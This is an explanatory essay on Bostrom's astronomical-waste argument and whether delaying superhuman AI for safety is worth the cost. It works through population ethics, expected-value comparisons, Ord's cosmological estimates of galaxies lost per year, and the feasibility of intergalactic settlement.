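# Astronomical waste and the cost of delaying superhuman AI

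## The choice between building superhuman AI sooner and building it more safely

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No one has built it yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence slightly more strictly, as AI that can surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether people should build such a system as soon as they can or wait until they know how to make it safe.

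One way to judge what we lose by delaying superhuman AI is to start from the size of the universe. An advanced civilisation could in principle settle a great many galaxies and support vast numbers of people living good lives. Each year that it starts late, stars burn and nobody uses their energy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that the loss from each year of delay is immense in absolute terms but very small as a share of the whole future, so anyone who wants the largest number of good lives should put safety ahead of speed. Bostrom was writing about advanced technology in general. Superhuman AI is now the central case because it could bring forward most other technologies and could also end the human future.

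### Waiting near human level, or going ahead

People who favour waiting usually want to use the time for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, but they disagree about when to pause AI development. Michael Dickens, in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), reports that some people would pause only when AI reaches roughly human ability, because they think it will not be catastrophically dangerous before then and expect human-level AI to help with safety research. Dickens himself wants a pause as soon as possible. He argues that human-level AI would be so economically valuable that a pause at that stage would be harder to bring about.

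The basic case for holding back is that safety research takes time, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). If developers lack the time at each stage to make the next stage safe, humanity may not survive. The main worry is the step from human-level to superhuman AI. In a 2026 podcast interview summarised by Reed (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving grants that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through that step.

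Building superhuman AI sooner also has benefits. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superhuman AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Wars and engineered diseases could also ruin the future during a delay, and a well-behaved superhuman AI might help prevent them. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, counts the loss of this protection among its drawbacks.

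The choice has become a practical one in 2026. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense when it was first proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. In September 2026 he called for slower progress in AI capabilities, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Other AI executives have also said that they want to slow down, but competition, geopolitics and the US government's reluctance stand in the way, according to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* had already recommended an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The newest official statement is the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*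 (30 November 2026). In it, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and asked other governments to agree that humans must always keep control. He proposed oversight, disclosure and independent checks, but did not ask for a pause.

### Whose interests count

Suppose a ten-year delay would make superhuman AI safer. Two people who agreed on that and every other fact could still disagree about whether to wait, because they count different people's gains and losses.

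On the impersonal view, we judge outcomes by all the lives they contain, including the lives of people who will exist only if we make a particular choice. If a couple could have a child who would have a happy life, then on this view that happiness is itself a reason to have the child, although the couple may have stronger reasons not to.

On the person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who already exist, or will exist whatever we choose, matters. Suppose a hospital can pay for either an operation that gives a living patient five more years or a fertility treatment that leads to a new person with eighty good years ahead. Setting aside what the would-be parents want, someone with a person-affecting view would pay for the operation, because if the hospital refuses the fertility treatment, no one has missed out on the eighty years.

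In practice, the person-affecting view comes close to counting only people who are alive now, even though somebody will be alive in the next century whatever we do. A change large enough to move the date of superhuman AI would also change who meets whom and when they conceive, so different children would be born. After a few generations, the people in the delayed world would be different individuals from those in the other world. Bostrom concludes in a footnote to the 2003 paper that an action with a significant effect on the future will typically leave no future person better or worse off than that same person would otherwise have been.

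Ten years is a long time for people alive today, and hundreds of millions of them will die in that time. On the impersonal view, it is a very small part of a future that might last billions of years. Extinction is terrible on the person-affecting view because it would cut short some eight billion lives, and on the impersonal view also because it would prevent every life that would have followed. Matthew Barnett, a critic of the usual case for delay, writes in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* that its supporters accept that people alive today would die sooner and suffer longer than they had to, but consider this harm negligible compared with preventing a catastrophe that could wipe out all future generations. Someone who counts only people alive today can reach that conclusion only if the delay removes a great deal of risk.

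The best-known impersonal theory is total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being across all lives. When or where a life takes place doesn't affect the sum, so a happy life ten million years from now adds as much as an equally happy one today. Some people with other impersonal views value diversity or human achievement as well as well-being, and some think the ten-billionth happy life adds less than the first.

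### Putting a number on risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed nobody, but a war that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe.

Writers on the subject measure changes in this risk in percentage points. A fall from 10% to 9% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both one percentage point, although the first reduces the risk by a tenth and the second by half.

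To compare a change in risk with a change in timing they use expected value, the average of an option's possible results with each result weighted by its probability. Take two rescue plans:

- Plan A certainly saves 50 people: 1 × 50 = 50 lives.
- Plan B has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives.

Plan B has the higher expected value, even though it has a nine in ten chance of saving no one. Many people feel some reluctance to choose such a plan, and their reluctance grows as the chance of success gets smaller and the payoff gets larger. One can reject the assumption that options should be ranked by expected value.

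Percentage points are the right unit for measuring reductions in existential risk if a catastrophe would leave nothing of value. Let V be the value of the future if no existential catastrophe happens, and r the chance of one. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r) × V, so lowering r by one percentage point adds 0.01 × V, whether r started at 90% or at 2%.

### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

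In Bostrom's 2003 paper, "astronomical waste" refers to an opportunity cost, the value that people forgo by starting late on using the universe's resources. Civilisation still spreads to the stars in this scenario, only later. Other writers have since used the phrase for a much larger loss. *Astronomical waste*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives several examples. In one, the researcher Carl Shulman refers to the astronomical waste that would follow if an asteroid wiped out humanity, meaning the loss of the whole future.

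In Bostrom's sense, astronomical waste is the cost of delay and a reason to hurry, but in the later sense it is the loss of the whole future and a reason to be careful, even if that means delay. A sentence such as "astronomical waste is the strongest reason to prevent extinction" makes sense only in the later sense, and will confuse a reader who has just learned Bostrom's. The EA Forum entry suggests calling the loss of the whole future "astronomical stakes", which leaves "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay. That distinction is worth keeping because Bostrom's argument compares the two losses.

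### The ratio claim and the scale claim

Two conclusions often travel together in this literature, and they need different premises.

According to the EA Forum entry, reducing existential risk matters far more than speed for the value of the long-run future. The entry uses round numbers to support this. Failing to use the universe's resources for a decade might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth of it in expectation. By these figures, the risk is a million times worse than the delay.

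The scale claim is that the far future outweighs all present concerns. It is a strong form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a version in which the far future begins about a century from now. Their benchmark for doing good in the present is providing mosquito nets in malarial regions, which saves a life for about $4,000. They argue that the best ways of spending money on the far future do many times more expected good.

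That argument works only if the future is very large. Greaves and MacAskill cite scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century, to 10⁴⁵, if conscious digital beings fill the Milky Way. The ratio claim does not depend on the size of the future, which cancels out because the claim compares two shares of the same future. The table applies the EA Forum entry's two shares to totals of 10¹⁴, 10⁴⁵, and 100 billion lives, the last for a person who gives the whole future no more weight than that.

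| Weight of the whole future, in lives | Loss from a ten-year delay (one billionth) | Gain from cutting existential risk by 0.1 percentage points (one thousandth) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ (100 billion) | 100 | 100 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 100,000 | 100 billion |
| 10⁴⁵ | 10³⁶ | 10⁴² |

In every row the gain is a million times the loss, so the ratio claim holds throughout. But neither column includes the effect of a delay on people alive now. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years. If superhuman AI would have saved a fifth of them, and each death counts as one life lost, the delay means 124 million lives lost. In the top row, that exceeds the gain from reducing the risk, even after adding the roughly eight million living people the reduction saves in expectation. In the other two rows, the gain to the future is far larger than the loss of 124 million lives.

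So a person can accept the ratio claim, reject the scale claim, and sensibly oppose the delay. A case for waiting must also show either that the future matters enough to outweigh the harm to people alive today, or that the delay reduces risk enough to make up for that harm by benefiting those same people. A larger cut in risk would change the result in the top row, because a full percentage point is worth a billion lives there.

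An objection to the argument can therefore weaken one claim without weakening the other. Giving every future life a hundredth of the weight of a present one weakens the scale claim but not the ratio claim, because it shrinks the loss from delay and the gain from safety by the same factor. The ratio claim can be disputed by questioning the share of the future that a delay loses or the share that it saves by improving safety. A year is a far larger share of a future that lasts a million years than of one that lasts ten billion, and a delay that does nothing for safety has no gain to offset even a tiny loss.

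## Bostrom's 2003 argument, step by step

Bostrom's paper takes up seven pages of the journal *Utilitas*. With a few unstated steps filled in, its argument goes like this:

1. With advanced technology, a civilisation could use the stars in our part of the universe to support an enormous number of people.
2. Those people would have lives worth living.
3. Worthwhile lives add up. An outcome with more of them is better, however many there are already and whenever they take place.
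4. So every second by which humanity puts off settling the stars costs an enormous amount of value.
5. An existential catastrophe could prevent humanity from ever settling the stars, and would then cost all of that value.
6. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions can move the date of settlement by years or decades at most.
7. So a change in the date affects a minute share of the value at stake, and even a small change in the chance of catastrophe affects a much larger share.
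8. So anyone who wants the largest expected number of good lives should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed.

A reader who stopped at step 4 would conclude that humanity should hurry.

### Counting the lives

Bostrom begins with someone else's estimate that at least 10⁴⁶ lives are lost for each century of delay. He does not rely on this estimate, because it assumes that people could put all the energy now being wasted to good use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

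His own count covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars. He borrows an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, if engineers could build it with molecular precision. He puts the processing power of a human brain at no more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, and assumes that simulating a person's surroundings would take little more. One star could then power the simulation of 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ human minds.

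Some readers will doubt that a simulated mind is a person, so Bostrom also estimates how many biological humans could live. He supposes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than now live on Earth.

| | Digital people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives per second, if a life lasts a century | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
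| Bostrom's figure per second | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The last two rows differ because of rounding. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so 10³⁸ lives per century comes to 3.2 × 10²⁸ per second. Bostrom rounds this up to 10²⁹, which is roughly three times too high, and later writes "more than 10²⁹", which his inputs don't support. He rounds the biological count down, so his two figures per second are a factor of 10¹⁶ apart, although the populations behind them are only 10¹⁵ apart. The rounding doesn't affect his argument, since he says he only needs the numbers to be huge.

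Later estimates differ from Bostrom's by orders of magnitude. For a settled Milky Way, Greaves and MacAskill cite 10²⁵ biological or 10³⁴ digital lives per century. Bostrom's assumptions, applied to a galaxy of 100 billion stars, would give 10²¹ biological lives per century, ten thousand times fewer, or 10³⁶ digital lives, a hundred times more.

### The apparent case for speed

Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more than a thousand times as many lives as there are people alive today, even on the biological count. Bostrom remarks that few other good causes could match that, and a utilitarian might conclude that nothing matters as much as faster technology.

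A civilisation that arrives a second earlier can support additional lives, because it uses an extra second of starlight and still has all the starlight that comes afterwards. If people could store the unused energy for later, an early start would gain much less.

### From speed to safety

This case for speed leaves out the chance that nobody ever settles the stars. To compare that loss with the loss from delay, let T be the number of years the settled region can support life, and suppose each year has the same value, v. The whole future is then worth T × v.

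- A delay of d years loses d × v.
- Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × T × v.

The two are equal when d = 0.01 × T. If T is a billion years, one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of 10 million years.

Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years", but he doesn't show how he calculated it. A billion years is a low estimate for T, since galaxies last for billions of years, and if T were five billion years, the break-even delay would be 50 million. The break-even delay also rises a little because starting late loses nothing if humanity goes extinct before it starts. If safety work lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, delay causes a loss in only 81% of cases, and the break-even delay for a billion-year future is about 12.3 million years.

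For a realistic delay, such as ten years, the loss is one part in 100 million. Cutting the risk by 0.000001 percentage points would offset it. Newer estimates of the cosmic loss cover the whole reachable universe instead of one supercluster but use the same kind of comparison.

Bostrom overstates the result slightly when he writes that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its date. A one-year delay that lowered the risk by one in a trillion would do more harm than good, because the delay itself would lose one billionth of the future's potential value.

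Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", and that the instruction to maximise expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!". He limits this conclusion to people who want to maximise total well-being. He says someone who cares only about existing people also has to weigh those people's chance of living long enough to benefit.

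### What the argument needs

The argument requires value to add up across people, so that one person's happiness counts no less because many other happy people exist. Non-utilitarians who value friendship, good character or beauty can make the same argument if those goods add up too. Bostrom also allows for values such as diversity, which might grow more slowly as the population rises, as long as a significant part of what matters keeps adding up. Diminishing value strengthens the case for safety over speed. If the trillionth life adds less than the thousandth, a delay that slightly reduces a huge population loses very little value, whereas extinction also removes the lives that would have added most.

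The argument assumes that when a life is lived makes little or no difference to how much it counts. Bostrom thinks the argument survives "some degree" of discounting but doesn't say how much. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, even a billion years would count for only about as much as one undiscounted century.

The future lives must also be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because most people think that lives today are worth living and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But a civilisation that could provide good conditions might not do so. In a 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether average future well-being will be positive. If it were negative, a delay would prevent suffering, and preventing extinction would make total well-being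 worse.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a delay moves the whole future later and changes nothing else about it. This is the least obvious of the assumptions, and Bostrom doesn't examine it.

### When an earlier start adds value

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a way to test it in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He graphs the value humanity achieves at each moment against time, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Advancing all kinds of progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left, and a delay shifts it to the right.

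Whether the shift adds anything depends on how the curve ends. Suppose that humanity's end has a fixed date, such as the burning out of the sun. Advancing progress by a year then removes one year at today's level and adds one year at the final level:

gain ≈ (final value per year − present value per year) × years advanced

Now suppose that progress itself brings about the end, for instance because a certain invention always leads to extinction soon after someone makes it. Advancing progress by a year also brings that invention forward by a year. Humanity skips a year at today's level and gets nothing in return:

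gain ≈ −(present value per year) × years advanced

Suppose life today is worth 1 unit a year and life at the end is worth 1,000. Advancing progress by a year gains 999 units if the end date is fixed, but loses 1 if the end also comes a year sooner. A year's delay does the reverse, losing 999 units in the first case and gaining 1 in the second. The delay is like arriving a day late at a holiday cottage. You lose a day of holiday if the booking ends on a fixed date, but if it runs for seven days from your arrival, you lose none and gain a day at home.

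Greaves and MacAskill reached the same two results in their 2019 draft, and they show how large the gain can be when the date civilisation ends is fixed. If civilisation finishes with 10¹⁷ people whose lives are ten times as good as ours, one extra year at that level is worth over a hundred thousand times as much as the whole lives of everyone alive today.

Bostrom's case is close to the one with a fixed end date, because stars burn down at the same rate however soon people reach them. Ord reads him as describing a temporary advance, which makes growth happen earlier but doesn't change the timing of the long decline as the stars die. The advance is worth the difference between the value of a year at the peak and the value of a year today, multiplied by the number of years gained. If the peak is a long plateau far above today's level, a year's delay loses about one year of plateau, as the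 10-million-year calculation assumes.

Neither of Ord's formulas includes the length of the future, so an extra year at the final level is worth the same whether the future lasts a million years or a billion. Reducing existential risk, however, protects every year, so its value grows in proportion to the length of the future. On Ord's figures, for a species that would otherwise last a million years, advancing progress by one year is about as good as raising its chance of survival by one in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, because advancing progress by a full year might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

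The comparison depends on the shape of the curve. Ord says that an advance could be worth more than reducing risk if value at the end were far above the average, and gives exponential growth as an extreme case. He also suggests that a civilisation spreading in every direction might grow with the cube of time, like the volume of space it occupies. The table shows how long a delay would cancel the gain from reducing risk by one percentage point, assuming a future of a billion years and ignoring the small correction for extinction.

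| How the future goes | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| Long plateau, fixed end | 10 million years |
| Growth with the cube of time, fixed end | 2.5 million years |
| Growth of 2% a year until a fixed end | 6 months |
| Progress brings about the end | None: the delay costs nothing |

The third row would overturn Bostrom's conclusion for most delays, but it is hard to believe. Growth of 2% a year for only ten thousand years would multiply value by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially over very long periods because of physical limits. With cubic growth, the break-even delay falls to a quarter of Bostrom's figure, still far longer than any delay people are considering.

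Ord warns that these formulas compare particular futures whose end is already known. If humanity faces some danger every year, reaching a safer stage sooner could mean fewer years of exposure, so an advance could be good even if progress also brings other dangers forward. Real efforts to speed up or slow down progress also affect some fields more than others. The proposed delay to superhuman AI, for example, is meant to hold back AI capabilities while safety research continues. The model of a pure shift gives a reasonable estimate of how much starlight would go unused because of such a delay, but not of how much safer the delay would make us or what else it would change.

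### Arriving sooner and arriving somewhere better

In *How useful is "Progress"?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2013) makes a related argument that doesn't rely on cosmology. He argues that speeding up progress only brings the same future sooner, so it does little for the world unless we are in a rush. Bostrom would agree about the priorities but would consider the loss from delay larger, since he thinks even one second's delay wastes trillions of potential lives.

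Christiano's distinction is useful for sorting proposals. Building more data centres mostly changes when superhuman AI arrives, while finding a reliable way to give it good goals changes what happens when it does. If a proposal does both, its effect on where we end up will usually matter more over the long run than its effect on timing.

Bostrom's slogan simplifies too much, because extinction is only one way the long-term future could be worse. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise what they call his Maxipok principle, that people who give equal weight to all times should care only about reducing existential risk. They argue that this would be right if the likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, with little in between. But a future could avoid catastrophe and still be much worse than it might have been. According to Forethought's *Against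 Maxipok*, a summary of the same work, values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and people could influence which ones do.

Suppose that a future without a catastrophe is equally likely to be worth 60 or 100, and that extinction is worth 0. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then adds 0.8. Moving two percentage points of probability from the future worth 60 to the one worth 100 also adds 0.8, without changing existential risk. Someone who followed the slogan strictly would ignore the second option even if it were much easier. This objection doesn't undermine the case for putting safety before speed, because improving a long future by a small proportion is also worth far more than starting it a year sooner. But it does mean that a delay could do harm that isn't counted in the risk figures, for example by giving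 a worse government time to take control.

### Superintelligence "as soon as possible"

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Bostrom published the same year, applies this kind of reasoning directly to superhuman AI. Bostrom argues that superintelligence is likely to arrive eventually if it is possible at all, so humanity will probably have to face its risks at some point. Once it exists, it could help to reduce other existential risks. His main example is advanced nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, which people might use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may avoid the danger from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. He concludes that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

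This is consistent with *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom is still trying to minimise existential risk, and his reason for hurrying does not depend on the starlight wasted by delay. The weak point is that great care may take time. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving nanotechnology without superintelligence to help, and an 80% chance of surviving superintelligence if it is built now. Building superintelligence first gives an 80% chance of survival, assuming it entirely removes the danger from nanotechnology. Waiting until after nanotechnology gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. But if the extra years of safety research raised the chance of surviving superintelligence to 90%, waiting would give 81% and be slightly safer.

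## How much of the reachable universe is lost for each year of delay

Bostrom's break-even delay of 10 million years depends on a rough guess at how long the stars will last. Measurements of the universe's expansion allow a better estimate, because expansion carries galaxies permanently out of reach. The annual loss rate, δ, is the fraction of the future's value lost for each year of delay. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of up to 0.01 ÷ δ years, again ignoring the small correction for extinction.

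### Why galaxies slip out of reach

Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in the Local Group. Outside such groups, the space between galaxies is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that this expansion is speeding up. Physicists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, a property of empty space that nobody can yet explain. In the standard model of cosmology, the density of dark energy is constant, and cosmic distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

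In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Ord calculates how far anything leaving Earth could travel in an expanding universe. He measures distances on a map of the universe as it is today, which doesn't stretch as space expands. Light leaving now covers one light year on this map in its first year, but only half a light year per year once cosmic distances have doubled, and a quarter once they have doubled again.

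These shrinking steps add up to a finite distance. If distances doubled every 12 billion years from today, light would cross about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, and so on, never getting past 17.3 billion in total. Ord's limit is slightly lower because space is now expanding a little faster than its long-run rate. He calculates that light released at the Big Bang could eventually cross 62.9 billion light years. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, which leaves 16.5 billion for a ray that sets out today.

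Ord calls the sphere with this radius the affectable universe. He calculates from an estimate of galaxy density that it contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. That is less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe.

Each year the radius shrinks by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportion of galaxies lost is three times the proportion by which the radius shrinks:

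δ ≈ 3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to 1 part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, 50 million years would lose 1%, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable.

Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore offset about 50 million years of delay, five times Bostrom's figure. A ten-year delay loses about 30 galaxies, which a cut in existential risk of 0.0000002 percentage points would offset. Ord points out that a one-year delay would also make up for the loss it causes if it improved what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by 1 part in 5 billion.

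These figures are based on the assumptions that value is proportional to the number of galaxies reached and that building superhuman AI a year later means launching the first ships a year later. If something else held up the launch, the loss from delaying AI would be smaller.

### Two other ways to estimate the loss

In a 2013 post also called *Astronomical waste*, Christiano gets a similar figure without detailed cosmology. The universe is at least 10 billion years old, so he argues that the value within reach should not be shrinking by more than about 1 part in 10 billion a year. If it were shrinking much faster, most of it would probably be gone already. On this estimate, reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least 100 million years.

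The argument gives an order of magnitude but doesn't set a strict limit. Ord's rate is about twice Christiano's ceiling. Something that set out from here at the Big Bang could have reached about 50 times the volume we can reach now, which means an average loss of roughly 1 part in 3.5 billion a year over the history of the universe. Still, a more exact calculation has changed the answer by only a factor of two or three, and only a far larger error would make a decade's delay important.

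Delay also wastes starlight. If a civilisation lived on starlight alone and the stars shone steadily for another 10 billion years, each year of delay would waste 1 part in 10 billion of the light. Adding the galaxies lost to expansion would bring the total loss to about 1 part in 3.3 billion per year, so a delay of about 33 million years would lose one percentage point.

Ord thinks the wasted starlight may hardly matter, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy, more than 50 times as much. Nobody knows whether a civilisation could practically collect this energy, but if it could, it would lose little by arriving after the stars had burned for a while.

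### Whether anyone could make the journey

All of this assumes that travel between galaxies is possible. The most detailed case for that is Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). Their plan starts with machines that take Mercury apart and turn half of it into solar collectors around the Sun. Energy from each collector helps build more, so the job takes about 31 years. Magnetic launchers then fire probes directly at every galaxy within range. On arrival, each probe brakes with a rocket, lands on an asteroid or planet, and builds copies of itself.

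The payload is a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg regard an acorn, which weighs a gram or more, as a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making acorns. Launching probes to some 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the collectors' output if the probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and brake by nuclear fusion. With a 500-tonne payload, it would take about 11,400 years, which is still a tiny fraction of the 50 million years it takes to lose 1% of the galaxies.

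However, nobody has built anything like these machines. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that it is much easier to show that a design is compatible with known physics than to show when or how anyone could build it. They consider braking the least conservative part of their plan. Their slowest probes use nuclear fission, and the fuel they need rises steeply if the reactor achieves less than the assumed 90% of theoretical efficiency.

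Dust is another difficulty. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the force of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that an unshielded probe could fold up to an exposed area of one square centimetre, and calculate that about 31 launches would get one probe to the most distant galaxies. But the number of launches rises exponentially with the area. By the same formula, an equally fragile unshielded probe of ten square centimetres would need more than 700 trillion launches per galaxy. A shield or a slower flight could avoid the need for so many launches. At 80% of light speed, two of the small probes per galaxy are enough.

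The travellers would also have to survive for millions of years between galaxies. Ord thinks this would be especially hard for biological humans, so settling other galaxies probably depends on machines that either carry digital minds or raise people on arrival.

The strongest reason to doubt that other galaxies can be settled is that nobody seems to have done it already. By Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, probes sent out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies. If settlement is as easy as they suggest, the absence of visitors needs explaining. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, in which case the absence is no evidence that settlement is hard. But civilisations may usually destroy themselves first, or settlement may be much harder than it appears.

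*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests instead that intelligent civilisations may be unable to keep growing exponentially, so even technologically capable ones could expand slowly or hardly at all. This objection applies more to a civilisation that has to use up each new world to reach the next than to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which needs only two or three rounds of copying to reach every star within range.

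### Slower ships, or none

Ord shows that ships travelling at a constant fraction of light speed can reach that same fraction of the distance light can. At 10% of light speed, they could reach a thousandth of the galaxies, about 20 million instead of 20 billion. This smaller region shrinks by the same proportion each year, so a year's delay still loses about 1 part in 5 billion of it.

The expansion of the universe slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes, so a ship has to keep re-accelerating to hold a constant speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes set off at half the speed of light, coast, and get about 4 billion light years away, half as far as they would if they kept re-accelerating.

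Ord's result holds roughly for speeds down to 2% of light speed, below which the uneven distribution of nearby galaxies starts to matter. A ship slower than about 0.2% of light speed could not easily escape the Milky Way. A civilisation confined to this galaxy would lose nothing to cosmic expansion, only the energy its stars gave off before it could use them, and the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years.

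Waiting for better engines could gain more galaxies than the delay loses. Raising the top speed by 1% would increase the number of reachable galaxies by about 3%, which is as many as would be lost in a delay of roughly 150 million years.

If humanity never leaves Earth, δ depends on how long the planet stays habitable, which Greaves and MacAskill put at about a billion years, citing an earlier estimate. A year's delay then loses at most 1 part in a billion, so reducing risk by one percentage point would offset a delay of 10 million years. The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a more cautious figure of about 500 million years in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, which halves the break-even delay to 5 million years.

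Ruling out space settlement weakens the scale claim much more than the ratio claim, because even 5 million years is far longer than any proposed delay.

Someone who is unsure whether settlement is possible can average across the rows of estimates. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that humanity reaches all 20 billion galaxies, and that otherwise it stays on Earth. Even if each galaxy were worth only as much as Earth, the futures with settlement would account for about 20 million times as much expected value as those without it. The average δ, weighted by expected value, would therefore be almost exactly Ord's.

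### If other civilisations want the same galaxies

Ord's calculation treats the universe as empty. If other civilisations are spreading too, a late start could also lose galaxies to them.

Suppose rivals on every side set out at the same time we could have, travel at the same speed as us, close to that of light, and would meet us a billion light years from Earth if we started on time. If we start a year late, they get half a light year farther before they meet us. The volume of our region then shrinks by 3 × 0.5 ÷ 1 billion, or about 1 part in 670 million, so a delay of 6.7 million years would cancel out the benefit of reducing risk by one percentage point. If the rivals were closer, each year of delay would lose a larger fraction of our region.

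We can't rule out such rivals just because we can't see them. Ord explains that a civilisation expanding towards us at half the speed of light would appear to approach at the full speed of light, because it would be following not far behind its own light. If it expanded at close to the speed of light, it would arrive almost as soon as we could see it.

Whether galaxies taken by other civilizations count as a loss depends on what those civilizations do with them. On the impersonal view, a happy alien's life counts as much as an equally happy human's, so moving the border between us and them loses nothing if they would use the galaxies as well as we would.

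But the same reasoning makes human extinction a smaller loss. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a forum post, estimates that if humanity never spread into space, other civilisations would take at least 84% of the resources it would have used. If they used them equally well, human survival would add at most the remaining 16%. If nobody else could also use the galaxies we lose through delay, one percentage point of extinction risk would then be worth at most 8 million years of delay, which is 16% of 50 million. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold together, since civilisations able to take over our galaxies after our extinction could probably also take many of those we reach too late.

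The *Bayesian Investor Blog* made the more general point in 2007 that Bostrom's conclusion would fail if most of the universe were very probably occupied already, but reported finding no plausible argument for so high a probability. If every galaxy were occupied, neither extinction nor delay would change what happened beyond Earth, so the decision would depend on the consequences here.

### If computation gets cheaper as the universe cools

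A civilisation of digital minds might prefer to wait before using its resources, because computing could take less energy in a colder universe. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature at which the computer gets rid of its waste heat. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it is cooling as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will level off at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero.

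Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that the same energy could support 10³⁰ times as much computation once the universe gets colder. They suggest that advanced civilisations may already exist but be aestivating (sleeping through a hot season) until then.

A civilisation that plans to sleep for a trillion years has to collect its matter first, while it can still reach the other galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues say that the earlier the ships leave, the larger the region they can settle. A delay in launching still loses galaxies at Ord's rate, even if a delay in using them loses nothing.

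In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that sleeping until the universe cools gains nothing, because a computer doesn't have to release its waste heat into empty space. The universe is full of hot and cold objects, and an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure of bits and put the waste heat into the cold one. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two objects are from reaching the same temperature, not on the temperature of the sky.

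Waiting would become worthwhile only once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up all such differences. Bennett and colleagues argue that, until then, the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to take control of matter. Even inert material could enclose some of the cold radiation, letting a civilisation put waste heat there without losing it into open space.

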